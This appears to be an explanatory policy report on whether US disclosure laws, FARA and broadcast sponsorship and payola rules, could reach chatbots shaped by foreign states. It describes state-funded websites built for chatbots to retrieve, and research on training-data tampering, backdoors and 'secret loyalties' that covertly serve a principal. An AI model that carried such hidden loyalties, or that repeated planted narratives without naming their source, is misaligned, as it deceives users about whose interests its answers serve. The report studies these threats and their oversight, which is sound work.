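# Sponsorship disclosure rules for AI models that may carry covert state narratives

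## What a disclosure rule does, and how a state can shape a language model

Sponsorship disclosure rules require by law that whoever delivers a message tell the audience who is behind it. In the United States, people who do political or publicity work for a foreign government must register publicly under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA), and broadcasters must name whoever paid for the material they air. Lawmakers wrote these rules with print and broadcasting in mind, but people now also ask chatbots about foreign governments. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Some of the training text carries state narratives, which are accounts of events or institutions that a government promotes and which may be true, false or selective.

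In 2026, reporters at Drop Site News asked a chatbot whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. According to Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026), the chatbot answered only "Yes", and its top source was a website that an American firm, Clock Tower X, had made for the Israeli government. Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, is behind the firm. Its contract is worth $46.5 million, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), and most of the sites draw only a few hundred visitors a month because the firm built them for chatbots to find rather than for people to read.

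Clock Tower X disclosed its client. *China, Iran, and Sanctions* (2026), an article from one of its sites that the firm filed with the Department of Justice, carries a notice at the top and bottom that it is "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel". But someone who reads only the chatbot's answer may never see the notice, because it is on the web page. Readers who click through to a page like this learn that the site has a sponsor, but they still cannot tell whether the site influenced the "Yes". The model may have tended towards that answer already and then listed a page that supported it.

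### The four parts of a disclosure rule

A disclosure rule requires a message to identify its sponsor. Unlike a ban or a truth requirement, it lets the message stand even if it is inaccurate. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on FARA, the Department of Justice states that the law's purpose is to let the public know the source of certain information from foreign agents, so that people can evaluate it in an informed way. The department does not vouch for the accuracy of what agents file. The law requires agents to tell the truth about the sponsor, and lying in the registration is a felony, but it does not require the article that the sponsor paid for to be true.

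The distinction matters in practice because much sponsored material would pass a fact-check. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like a think tank, but it is a website that the American firm Piro runs on Israel's behalf. *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026) notes that some of the site's articles contradict the Israeli government. One calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted that explanation. A reader might accept every figure in such an article and still want to know who commissioned it.

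Tests of chatbots have often measured accuracy rather than disclosure. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, or from actors aligned with them. They put the questions to six chatbots with web access, which on average debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. In one answer, ChatGPT also told the user that the figures for a Taiwanese petition appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, which is close to a sponsorship notice. Because the experiment scored accuracy, it doesn't show how often chatbots name the state behind a claim that is true or merely one-sided.

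To work at all, a disclosure rule needs four parts, and FARA has each of them.

- **A trigger**, the fact that brings the duty into being. Under FARA, a person must be acting at the order, request, direction or control of a foreign principal (a foreign government, party, company or person) in certain kinds of work, such as politics or publicity.
- **A person who must declare.** FARA puts the duty on the agent, meaning the person or firm doing the work inside the United States, and not on the government abroad, which American officials could hardly compel.
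- **A notice to the audience.** Agents must label their material conspicuously, and the Department of Justice keeps a public register that anyone can search.
- **A way to catch those who stay silent.** Officials can send a letter of inquiry to a suspected agent, inspect a registered agent's books and go to court. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

Without the last part, the other three bind only people who were willing to be honest anyway. That part depends heavily on records. FARA registrants must keep their contracts, their correspondence with the foreign principal and their bank records, which inspectors read. The public also benefits from these records. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* could report what Piro billed for the Hanover Institute, including $900,000 on one invoice, because the invoices were in the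 firm's FARA filing.

### How a model comes by its answers

Four things can shape what a chatbot tells its user, and they leave very different traces.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model provider, the company that trains the model or offers it to users, trains it on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The model learns to predict how each passage continues, and in doing so it absorbs facts, phrasings and attitudes. Nobody writes down what view the model should take of a given government. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, contrast this with ordinary software, where developers write explicit instructions and a security tool can flag an altered line. If someone slants the training data, the finished model shows no obvious sign of it.

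*Fine-tuning*, which researchers also call post-training, comes afterwards and uses much less data. The provider chooses this data with care, and it may include example answers or people's ratings of which of two answers is better. Fine-tuning sets the model's tone and refusals, and often its stance on disputed questions.

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's question, usually hidden from the user. It involves no training, so a provider can rewrite it in an afternoon and change the answers for every user at once.

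*Retrieval* means that the chatbot fetches web pages when asked a question and bases its answer on them. The answer can depend heavily on which pages are available, as the Global Disinformation Index, a group that tracks online disinformation, showed in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Researchers asked two models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It had not, so no mainstream outlet had written about it, but Russian state-aligned sites had announced its capture. Mistral Large, a French model, answered that Russia had taken the village. Claude Sonnet 5, from the American company Anthropic, attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. When the researchers asked Mistral the question eight times, its answers ranged from saying that no evidence existed to confirming the capture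 outright.

Retrieval at least leaves a web address, and a chatbot could in principle pass on a label it found there. But these addresses can be incomplete as a record. In the GDI test, Claude searched the web in two ways and only one produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out where the content came from. Pretraining leaves no address, and Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, say it cuts information off from its source and so launders government text into something that looks objective.

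### Four routes from a state to a model

**State control of the developer.** A government can own the company that makes a model, instruct it, or bind it by law. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked three leading Chinese chatbots about Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. None gave any information about him. Waight and colleagues observe that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, most of the public worry was that the state regulating the company also had preferences about the model's answers. This kind of control requires no payment, since a legal duty is enough. The provider knows about it because its own staff have to carry out the instruction. Users can see a refusal, but they will have more trouble spotting a slightly warmer description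 of a leader.

**Paid publishing for models.** A state can pay someone to publish material where it will reach models, without involving the developer. In its agreement with Israel, Clock Tower X promised websites that would deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", Drop Site News reported. The money may pass through a conduit, an intermediary between the sponsor and the person who does the work. For example, the Israeli government's advertising agency used the European advertising group Havas, which paid Piro, the publisher of the Hanover Institute site. The model provider is not a party to any of these contracts, and its software collects the pages as it would any others.

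The sponsor and the payment are on record in both cases, but the effect is much less certain. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reported that Parscale's team claimed success and declined to publish data. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* described reporters' failed attempts to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the firm's sites.

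**Abundant state media.** A state narrative can also reach a model when nobody is trying to influence the model. Waight and colleagues use the term state-coordinated media for news text that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. Governments produce large quantities of this text for their own citizens. State outlets often put it online for free, while many independent publishers have made their work harder to access. Newspapers repeat the official wording closely, other sites copy it, and censors remove much of what would contradict it. Programs that gather training data from the web then collect what is left. Waight and colleagues found that this already shifts models' answers in a government's favour. They compare the mechanism to deliberate poisoning of training data but stress that it does not require intent.

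Abundance also affects what chatbots retrieve. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three international conflicts and told them each time to cite their sources. It counted state-aligned propaganda in 57 percent of the responses. Its category is broad enough to include both Al Jazeera and Pravda, and a chatbot can cite an outlet to dispute it, so the figure measures exposure more than persuasion.

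**Secret tampering with training.** In the last route, someone corrupts the pretraining or fine-tuning data so that the model acquires a behaviour its provider never chose. Banerjee and Aarne list foreign states and company insiders among those who might try this, and they distinguish three results. The crudest is a general political slant, which they think standard evaluations can detect fairly easily. The second is a backdoor, which is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular phrase or circumstance triggers the hidden behaviour. The third and most sophisticated is a secret loyalty.

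Journalists sometimes also call the work of Clock Tower X and Piro "poisoning", which obscures a useful distinction. Those firms publish ordinary, labeled articles that try to persuade any person or machine that reads them, while a tamperer hides both the act and its purpose from the company whose model is the target.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) and a summary of that paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, give the fullest definition of a secret loyalty. A model has one when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and operators, auditors, users and other affected people have not been told. The actor, whom Kwon and colleagues call the principal, could be a state, a corporation or an executive at an AI company.

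Under this definition, a model that favours a government only because the web is full of that government's newspapers has no secret loyalty, since nobody intended the result. A model whose developer openly documents whom it serves doesn't have one either; Kwon and colleagues call that loyalty overt. But a model does have a secret loyalty if its developer follows a state's instructions and conceals them, even though the provider knows everything. A secret loyalty can therefore come from state control of the developer as well as from an outsider's tampering.

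Intent can be hard to judge from the outside. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended. If it was unintended, it falls outside the definition, but users would have seen much the same answers either way.

Secret loyalties also vary in scope. A model with a narrow loyalty might perform a single fixed action, and only when given a password. With a broad loyalty, it might check every conversation for a chance to help its principal and choose how to do so. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for the broad kind and judge that current models lack the abilities for it. Kwon and colleagues also include the narrow kind, which researchers have already trained into openly available models. The wider definition is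 more useful for disclosure because a user would want to know about even a narrow loyalty to a state.

### What the older laws take for granted

Both FARA and the research on secret loyalties use "principal" to mean the one whose interests someone or something else serves. Under FARA, the agent is a person, who can sign a form and go to prison for lying on it. Broadcast sponsorship rules likewise depend on a payment and on someone who knows about it, either at the station or among those who supplied the programme. A request or direction from abroad may be enough for FARA to apply without a payment, but payments make up much of what agents must declare and much of what inspectors can trace. Together, the older laws assume a sponsor, a payment and a person who knows, and the four routes differ on these points.

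| Route | Is there a sponsor? | Is there a payment? | Does the model provider know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State control of the developer | Yes, the state | Not necessarily; law or ownership can suffice | Yes |
| Paid publishing for models | Yes, sometimes behind a conduit | Yes | Often not, though a label or public filing may be there to find |
| Abundant state media | Not for the model; the state backs the media | None aimed at the model | Perhaps in general, but not for a particular answer |
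| Secret tampering with training | Yes, but hidden | Possibly, for example to an insider | No, though an insider may |

The last column is the least clear-cut. A provider that has never heard of the Hanover Institute could look it up in the FARA register, so its ignorance partly depends on how hard it chooses to look. When state media is abundant, a provider can find plenty of government text in its training data but still has no way to tell a user which sentence of an answer that text has influenced.

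## 1934–1987: Registering foreign agents and labelling their propaganda

In March 1934 the House of Representatives set up a seven-member committee to investigate Nazi propaganda in the United States. John McCormack of Massachusetts was chairman and Samuel Dickstein of New York was vice chairman. The committee had a budget of only $30,000, but it could subpoena witnesses and documents. It took 4,320 pages of testimony in seven public hearings and 24 closed ones, and some of the most useful testimony was about money.

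### What the payment records showed

The committee investigated a small New York newspaper that Heinz Spanknoebel, the leader of a pro-Nazi group called the Friends of New Germany, had taken over by intimidation. He financed it largely through advertisements from German steamship lines and railways. The committee obtained documents from the companies. According to the House of Representatives' *Investigation of Nazi and Other Propaganda* (1935), the order to pay came from Germany, and the steamship lines paid $600 a month and the railways $200, however much space they used. Advertisers normally pay for space, so a flat monthly sum looked like a subsidy.

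The committee also questioned American publicists. Ivy Lee, one of the country's best-known public relations advisers, had a contract with I.G. Farben, a German chemical company. Lee admitted that his reports to the company dealt with political questions rather than trade, and that they were meant for the German government. He received $25,000 in cash. His son, who worked on the account in Berlin, saw nothing improper in the contract, and in Time's *Father & Son* he called it "a perfectly business-like contract" for advice on improving German-American relations. That description was accurate on paper, because the client was a private company. Postwar testimony at Nuremberg, in a copy from the Mazal Library, helps to explain the arrangement. The witness said that German firms, rather than the Propaganda Ministry, financed work of this kind, and that it was an advantage to use people whom nobody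 knew to be paid propagandists.

Carl Byoir & Associates, an American publicity firm, worked for the German Tourist Bureau for $6,000 a month. Carl Dickey, a junior partner, testified that $1,750 of this went to George Sylvester Viereck, a German-American writer who had helped to win the contract. Viereck admitted that he had discussed the contract beforehand with a member of the German cabinet. The German consul general in New York paid the first $4,000 in cash, although the client was the tourist bureau. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that McCormack asked Dickey whether the consul had paid for publicity on statements favouring antisemitism. Dickey said yes, but added that the statements covered many other subjects.

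The committee, which was hardly neutral about its subject, judged that the firm's services were largely propaganda. The evidence for the payments is stronger, because people who had made or received them described them to the committee.

At the first public hearing, McCormack had said that efforts to replace American government with a system that denied basic freedoms "ought to be exposed, forbidden, and prevented if necessary". But the committee recommended only exposure for publicists. Anyone who represented a foreign government, party or business would have to register with the Secretary of State and disclose their employer, services and pay. This was roughly the information the committee had obtained by questioning Lee and Dickey.

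Congress enacted the proposal in 1938 as FARA. In a 1937 report quoted in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (Barry, 2026), the House Judiciary Committee wrote, "Such propaganda is not prohibited under the proposed bill". The committee wanted Americans to know who promoted and paid for the propaganda, but it also hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propagandists. Disclosure can inform the public without deterring the speaker, because a speaker with a good case may lose little by naming a sponsor.

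### What an agent had to disclose

The 1938 Act required agents to register, file their contracts and report on their activities every six months. Viereck registered in September 1939 as American correspondent for a Munich newspaper, and he later filed a contract with the German Library of Information, an agency of the German government. The six-monthly form required a comprehensive statement of the nature of his business, and three times he answered "Author and journalist".

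He left out that he controlled and financed Flanders Hall, a publisher whose books attacked British foreign and colonial policy. Some of the books were presented as translations from French or Dutch but were translations of German books from an office in Berlin. He also left out that he helped write speeches for members of Congress and arranged for the speeches to be sent in Congress's free mail.

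A jury convicted Viereck, and the judge sentenced him to two to six years in prison, according to Time. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Viereck v. United States* (1943). The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict Viereck even if he had acted on his own behalf. But the Act required him to report only what he did "as agent of a foreign principal", and Chief Justice Harlan Stone refused to read this as covering everything he did while he was an agent. Stone reasoned that courts could not extend a criminal law to conduct that Congress had left out, even if it seemed to deserve punishment. The evidence might well have persuaded a jury that Viereck did all of it for Germany, but the judge had not required the jurors to decide that.

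Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by William Douglas. He thought the ruling let agents who were caught escape by claiming that whatever they had failed to report was their own idea. In his view, the law rested on trust that people can tell true from false if they have adequate information, and a label stops them from believing that a message "comes from a disinterested source".

By then Congress had already closed the gap. Its 1942 amendments required registrants to describe all their business, although the Court would not apply that rule to Viereck retroactively. The amendments also moved FARA's administration from the State Department to the Department of Justice. For the first time, they required registrants to label the propaganda itself and send copies to the government. Previously, readers had to look up the information in a register.

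The war also led Congress to relax the rules for allies. The House of Representatives (1942) described a lighter form of disclosure for representatives of countries whose defence was vital to America's own. Their governments had to supply details of the agents' identities and activities, and the agents had to identify their material and believe it to be truthful. The condition about truthfulness was unusual because the law does not otherwise address whether material is true. The exemption is still in the Act, but the Department of Justice states that no government currently qualifies for it.

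### From propagandists to lobbyists

After the war, officials made little use of FARA. In one of the best-known cases, prosecutors charged the scholar and civil rights leader W.E.B. Du Bois in 1951 for distributing an anti-nuclear petition on behalf of a French organisation. The court acquitted him, but the case wrecked his career. Barry argues that the government brought the case partly to discredit him over his alleged Communist sympathies.

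Foreign governments lobbied Congress hard over sugar legislation in the early 1960s. Congress amended FARA in 1966 to give it a new purpose, protecting government decisions from this kind of influence. Senator J. William Fulbright said that "the trench coat has been replaced by the gray flannel suit". The amendments added definitions of "political activities" and "political consultant", clarified the exemptions and gave the Attorney General more power to enforce the law.

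He and his successors seldom used it. The Department of Justice brought seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015, and enforcement revived after Russia's interference in the 2016 election. In 1990, congressional auditors found that only about half of the foreign lobbyists who should have registered had done so. The true share may have been lower, because the auditors could not count agents who stayed hidden.

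### Does the label burden speech?

The 1942 amendments called the material that agents had to label "political propaganda." In 1983 the Department of Justice told the National Film Board of Canada that three of its films, about nuclear war and acid rain, were political propaganda. Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show the films but did not want voters to see him as a distributor of foreign propaganda. He had a poll in which 49.1 percent of respondents said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who had arranged showings of foreign films that the department had classified as political propaganda.

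In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), all eight participating Supreme Court justices agreed that the threat to Keene's reputation entitled him to sue. The Court ruled five to three that Congress could use the term "political propaganda".

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Act did not stop anyone from showing the films. It required the agent to give the audience more information, and Keene could add his own, for example by explaining that Canada's interest in acid rain did not make its arguments wrong. Stevens thought it was the lower court that had kept information from the public, by blocking the use of the term. He also pointed out that the definition was more than four decades old and that nobody had shown it to have kept a significant number of films from audiences. Finally, Congress was free to define its own terms. The phrase "political propaganda" did not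 appear on the label, and Congress had defined it neutrally, so that it covered accurate and admirable work as well as misleading work.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, dissented. He argued that audiences react to the ordinary meaning of "propaganda" and to the authority of the government that applies the word, whatever the statute's definition. He quoted the "pitiless publicity" passage as evidence that Congress had meant to discourage the speech. He also argued that a burden on speech can be unconstitutional even when it works through public reaction, and that the government had not tried to justify this one. The Justice Department had told Congress that it would support a more neutral term.

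Stevens's argument from history is open to some doubt. A footnote in his opinion mentions a distributor whose potential customers turned down one of the films because of the classification. That is evidence of some effect, though one distributor's experience does not show how widespread the effect was.

The department had said that Keene did not need to keep the label on films he obtained, because only the foreign agent had a duty to label them. Blackmun wrote that if exhibitors could remove the label, "the information will never reach the public". His point matters for any message that reaches its audience through intermediaries.

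In *Meese v. Keene*, the Court did not decide whether the registration and labelling duties were constitutional, because that question was not before it. Congress replaced "political propaganda" with "informational materials" in 1995, which ended the dispute over the name. According to Barry, the fullest First Amendment analysis of the Act as a whole is still a 1972 federal district court decision, which upheld the Act. Lawmakers who wanted model providers to label state-sponsored answers could cite *Meese v. Keene* for the value of added information, but it would not guarantee that their law survived.

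### FARA's tests today

FARA now works as a series of tests, and the duty to register arises only if all of them are met.

Under the U.S. Code (2017), a private foreign company counts as a foreign principal just as a government does, so Ivy Lee's client would qualify today even without proof that his reports were passed on to the German government.

The order, request, direction or control that makes someone an agent can come from a foreign principal or from an intermediary that the principal controls or largely finances. In *United States v. German-American Vocational League* (1946), the Third Circuit rejected the argument that an agent must have an express contract. The vaguest word in the test is "request". Covington's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act ("FARA")* (2018), a law firm's guide last updated in March 2026, mentions only one court decision that touches on the word, and that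 decision does so briefly. The Justice Department says it looks for evidence of "tasking".

The agent must also do certain kinds of work within the United States: political activities, publicity or political consulting, handling money for the principal, or representing it before American officials. "Political activities" include anything that a person intends or believes will influence officials, or any section of the public, on American policy or on a foreign government's political interests. There is no minimum amount of such activity. The department has read the term very broadly. In 1984 it told an organisation that promoting tourism to a foreign country counted, because tourism brings that country money and jobs. Under that reading, Carl Byoir's firm would not have been exempt just because its client was called a tourist office.

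Several exemptions cover people who would otherwise meet these definitions. The most important for companies covers private, nonpolitical trade, and a related one covers activities that do not predominantly serve a foreign interest. Even a state-owned business can use these two, unless a foreign government directs the activities or the activities directly promote that government's political interests. Other exemptions cover diplomats, lawyers representing a disclosed client in court, and scholars and artists who stay out of politics. Lobbyists for private foreign clients can usually register under the less demanding domestic lobbying law instead.

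An American news service or publication does not become an agent through genuine journalism if Americans own at least 80 percent of it and no foreign principal owns, directs or finances it. Nebraska copied the 80 percent threshold into its own registration law. *The State of FARA* (Van Grack, Forrest and Karr, 2026) counts that law among five such state laws from 2025.

Anyone who is not exempt must register within ten days of agreeing to act and before starting work. The registration describes the principal and the terms of the agreement, and the agent updates it every six months. The agent must also file informational materials with the department within 48 hours of sending them out. Each item must carry a conspicuous statement that names the agent and the principal and says that the department holds more information. A broadcast must open with the statement read aloud.

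The rule is looser for websites. The label can go in a running header or footer, but Barry notes that it can also go on the home page or an "About Us" page. In that case, a chatbot that retrieves a single article may not retrieve the label, even though the publisher has complied with the law.

### Applying the tests to a model provider

Some of this applies easily to model providers. A company can be an agent, and in 2019 a federal court in Florida ordered one to register because it had agreed to broadcast a government-owned news agency's radio programmes. A model cannot be an agent under FARA, however independently it works, because the duty to register falls on people and organisations. Most other answers are inferences. Covington's guide lists no court decision or advisory opinion about a language model, and courts have said little about how the definitions apply even to ordinary publicity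 work.

Suppose a foreign government asks an American provider to have its chatbot describe a territorial dispute in the government's preferred terms, and the provider agrees. Read literally, FARA would require the provider to register, even if it were not paid, because it would be acting at a foreign principal's request to influence the American public on that government's political interests. The commercial exemptions would probably not apply, because a government had directed the work.

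A licensing deal is a harder case. A provider that agreed to carry a state news agency's text in its answers would look rather like the Florida broadcaster. But the broadcaster passed on whole programmes, whereas a chatbot might mix a few of the agency's sentences with other material. A single trial court's ruling does not settle how far the comparison holds.

A Chinese developer is a foreign principal because it is a foreign company, and an American subsidiary that promotes its political messages at its request could be its agent. The subsidiary would have a better claim to a commercial exemption if it only sold subscriptions. If the developer has no American office, FARA may not apply, because it covers activities "within the United States". The department considers an online platform to meet this requirement if it is "clearly viewable" in the country. Barry thinks this departs from the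 wording of the law, and no court has ruled on it.

In a 1940 opinion available on fara.us, the Attorney General considered printed "news and views" that people in Germany were mailing to Americans, including about 3,000 pounds of it on one Japanese ship. The treatment of the mail depended on whether the senders had complied with the registration laws. Officials could stop the material at a port, but they have no equivalent for a model that users can download.

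It is also unclear what counts as an order. A developer may slant its model's answers because a general censorship law at home requires it to, without any official ever mentioning the American audience. That law is a government command, but no reported authority decides whether it amounts to "tasking" the developer to influence Americans.

The department defines informational materials as physical or electronic items that an agent distributes on behalf of a foreign principal. Social media posts and text messages count, so the format of a chatbot's answer should not exclude it. If the chatbot's provider is an agent and the answer is part of its work for the principal, there is a good argument that the answer needs a conspicuous statement.

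Filing would be much more awkward. As the Supreme Court described it in 1987, the filing duty applied to printed material and to anything else the agent expected or intended to reach two or more people. A chatbot writes each answer for one user, but millions of users may receive answers with the same slant. A court could treat each answer as a private message or all the answers together as a publication. In the second case, the provider would have to file an enormous number of texts, each within 48 hours. The department could perhaps accept the underlying instruction or training data instead, but its current guidance does not provide for that.

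A publicity firm that writes web pages for a foreign government has to label them, and some registered agents now write such pages with chatbots in mind. The provider whose chatbot retrieves the pages has made no agreement with anyone. Like Keene, it has obtained labelled material from an agent and is showing it to its own audience. If the department took the same view as it did in the 1980s, the provider could leave the label off.

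The duty to label might still fall on the firm, because the statute covers an agent who causes material to be transmitted as well as one who transmits it directly. A firm that writes pages so that chatbots will repeat them arguably causes that material to be transmitted. But the firm does not write the chatbot's answer and cannot attach a statement to it, so a court would have to decide whether the law can still require the firm to label it.

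A provider that trains a model on state newspapers simply because they are free and plentiful is not acting at anyone's order or request, or under anyone's direction or control. It is therefore not an agent under any of FARA's tests, even if it knows that the model's answers favour a government. *Viereck* supports this conclusion, since the Court refused to extend the Act's criminal penalties to conduct outside its words, even for a registered agent. Barry adds that criminal liability requires a willful violation, which protects Americans who spread a foreign message without realising it.

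Secret tampering involves an instruction that the provider never receives. An employee who slanted the training data at a foreign government's request could well be an agent, and would then have to register. The provider would not acquire that duty merely by being deceived. The employee would have strong reason not to register, so officials would have to discover the tampering themselves and then trace it to a foreign principal.

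## 1959–2007: Payola and the duty to name a broadcast's sponsor

FARA puts its duties on the person who works for a foreign sponsor, and the Department of Justice let an exhibitor like Keene drop the label. American broadcasting law instead requires a station that carries a paid message to tell its audience who paid for it, regardless of who wrote it.

Congress took the duty to name a broadcast's sponsor from postal law. From 1912, publishers who used subsidised postage had to mark paid articles as advertisements, and the drafters of the Radio Act of 1927 expected stations to disguise advertising much as publishers had. *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting* (Kielbowicz and Lawson, 2004) traces the rule from the 1927 Act to section 317 of the Communications Act of 1934, which kept almost the same wording. If a station received money, services or anything else of value for broadcasting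 material, it had to announce who had paid for or supplied that material.

For years the rule was seldom needed, because companies that paid for programmes wanted listeners to know and often put their names in the title. Groups promoting ideas were less willing to be named. In the 1940s some stations carried a series from the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a business lobby, without naming it. Other programmes came from a "Citizens Committee" or a "Civic League". In 1944 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, told them to name the principal behind such agents if they knew of one. When one station objected to having to trace funds, the FCC answered that the station should find out where the money came from if a speaker wanted to buy airtime he did not seem able to afford.

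### Free films about a strike

In 1958 a Senate committee held hearings on a long strike at the Kohler Company, which made plumbing fixtures. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) paid a Washington television station to prepare hour-long daily summaries of the testimony and offered them to other stations for $475. When the stations declined, NAM gave the films away. The accompanying script credited the Washington station and did not mention NAM. A Minneapolis station fed the summaries to one in Fargo, North Dakota, which relayed them to others in the state, so some stations never dealt with NAM.

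The FCC ruled on at least 28 stations. It decided that a free film was something of value and that news reports were not exempt. It also faulted stations two steps away from the source, because clues in the films should have prompted a telephone call. It said stations owed "the highest degree of diligence" on controversial subjects. But it found no willful violations, and it only put a note in each station's file for the next licence renewal.

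The films summarised real testimony. NAM's contribution was the selection, and viewers could not allow for that without knowing who had made it.

### How investigators found the payments

In late 1959 a House subcommittee was investigating rigged television quiz shows when it received a letter from Burton Lane, president of a songwriters' guild. Lane wrote that "commercial bribery" determined which records many programmes played. The trade called the practice payola, meaning undisclosed payment to get material broadcast.

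The subcommittee used subpoenas to collect evidence of both payments and broadcasts. Broadcasting's *Make Rigging, Payola Crimes?* (1960) listed the witnesses for the first hearings, who included two disc jockeys and a record librarian whom the Cleveland station KYW had fired over payola. The subcommittee also demanded the financial records of a Cleveland record distributor. Broadcasting reported that it had already subpoenaed the files of a company that monitored programmes on the networks and 240 television stations. A spokesman would not explain that subpoena in detail, but the two sets of records could be compared to see who was paid and what went on air.

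Wesley Hopkins, one of the KYW disc jockeys, admitted taking $12,000 in "listening fees" from record companies over two years, according to History.com's *The Payola scandal heats up*. Other witnesses described payments from a few dollars to hundreds of dollars per song, and some disc jockeys had more than doubled their salaries. They insisted that the money had not affected their choice of music. That would have been very hard to disprove, but section 317 did not require anyone to disprove it, because the duty to announce a payment applies whether or not it influenced what was played.

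Dick Clark, host of the television show *American Bandstand*, was a harder case. Clark had interests in music publishers, record companies and a talent agency, and played music from which he stood to profit. He denied breaking any rule, and he had not taken money from outside firms. Statisticians for Clark and for the government disagreed about whether he favoured his own artists. His network, ABC, made him sell his music businesses. The industry later defeated an FCC proposal that broadcasters disclose their own financial interests. The law therefore covers broadcasters who take a sponsor's money but not those who promote things they own.

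The FCC had done little about any of this, although Kielbowicz and Lawson report that payola was well known in the industry. Commissioners routinely accepted gifts and entertainment from the stations they licensed. The chairman, John Doerfer, resigned in March 1960 after Congress learned that he had lied about his contacts with one broadcaster.

### What Congress changed in 1960

The 1934 wording covered payments to "the station". A promoter who secretly paid a disc jockey could argue that the station had received nothing. Outside studios and syndicators were also making more of the programmes, so someone could sell a plug before the station received the tape.

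Congress responded with the *Communications Act Amendments, 1960*. The law kept the station's duty to announce sponsors and added a duty to look for payments. A new section, now numbered 507, requires the people involved in a payment to report it.

The amendments also narrowed the rule. In March 1960 the FCC had startled the industry by declaring that even an ordinary free record required an announcement. The FCC received about 500 comments, and at the broadcasters' annual convention five commissioners gave four different interpretations of their own notice. Lawyers for the broadcasters then helped a House committee write an exemption. A station can use a free record or prop without an announcement if it identifies the item only as far as the use reasonably requires, but a large number of extra copies of the same record still counts as payment.

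Congress treated programmes on politics and controversial issues more strictly. For these, the FCC may require an announcement even if the sponsor supplied only a free film or script, provided the sponsor offered it as an inducement to broadcast the programme. This preserved the principle of the Kohler rulings.

### Sections 317 and 507, step by step

Section 317 requires the station to name the sponsor when the material airs. The station must also use "reasonable diligence" to learn from its employees, and from anyone else "with whom it deals directly" on a programme, of any payments. If someone reports a payment made earlier in the programme's production or supply, the station must name the sponsor as though it had taken the money itself.

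Section 507 applies to everyone who handles the money or the programme. A station employee who accepts payment for airing something must tell the station before the broadcast, and so must the person who pays. If the payment is made during production, both must tell the recipient's employer, whoever commissioned the programme or the station. Anyone who supplies a programme to someone else must pass on whatever they know, or have been told, about such payments. Each violation can bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

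Suppose a record promoter pays the host of a syndicated music programme $1,000 to praise a new single. The host works for a production company, which sells the programme to a radio station in Ohio. Before the broadcast, the host and the promoter must each make sure that the production company knows about the payment, and the company must tell the station when it supplies the programme. The station should also ask the company about such payments, and it must announce that the record company paid for the segment. The host may keep the money because, as the FCC explains, paying for airplay is legal if the station makes the announcement on time.

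Now suppose the host and the promoter say nothing. The production company has no information to pass on, and when the station asks, it truthfully answers that it knows of no payment. The station has probably been diligent enough, since it does not deal directly with the promoter. Listeners hear the praise but are not told that it was paid for. The host and the promoter have both committed a crime, but only they know about it, and both have good reason to keep quiet.

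The FCC's rule also exempts films made mainly for cinemas, so television stations that show them do not have to announce payments made during production. If a company paid to have its product in such a film, the station can show the film without naming the company.

### Payola returns

*The Payola scandal heats up* states the common view that the 1960 hearings reorganised payola rather than ending it. The best evidence for this came from New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, who subpoenaed four music companies in 2004. One of them, Sony BMG, agreed to pay $10 million in July 2005.

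Sony BMG's staff left written evidence of how they bought airplay and disguised the payments. RBR's *Sony BMG settlement spells out radio group involvement* quotes an e-mail in which a promotion executive told a colleague that "it cost us over 4000.00" to get the band Franz Ferdinand on a Buffalo station. The money paid for four trips to Miami and a hotel. The Moscow Times' *Sony BMG Settles for $10M in Payola Scandal* describes a 32-inch plasma television that executives offered to a San Diego programme director in return for playing Jennifer Lopez. To hide the gift in its accounts, the company asked her for the name and Social Security number of a fictitious contest winner.

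Sony BMG employees also called request lines to ask for the company's own songs, according to WNYC's *Sony Settles in Payola Case*. A station that played a song after such calls had received no gift or payment, and its staff may have believed they were responding to listeners.

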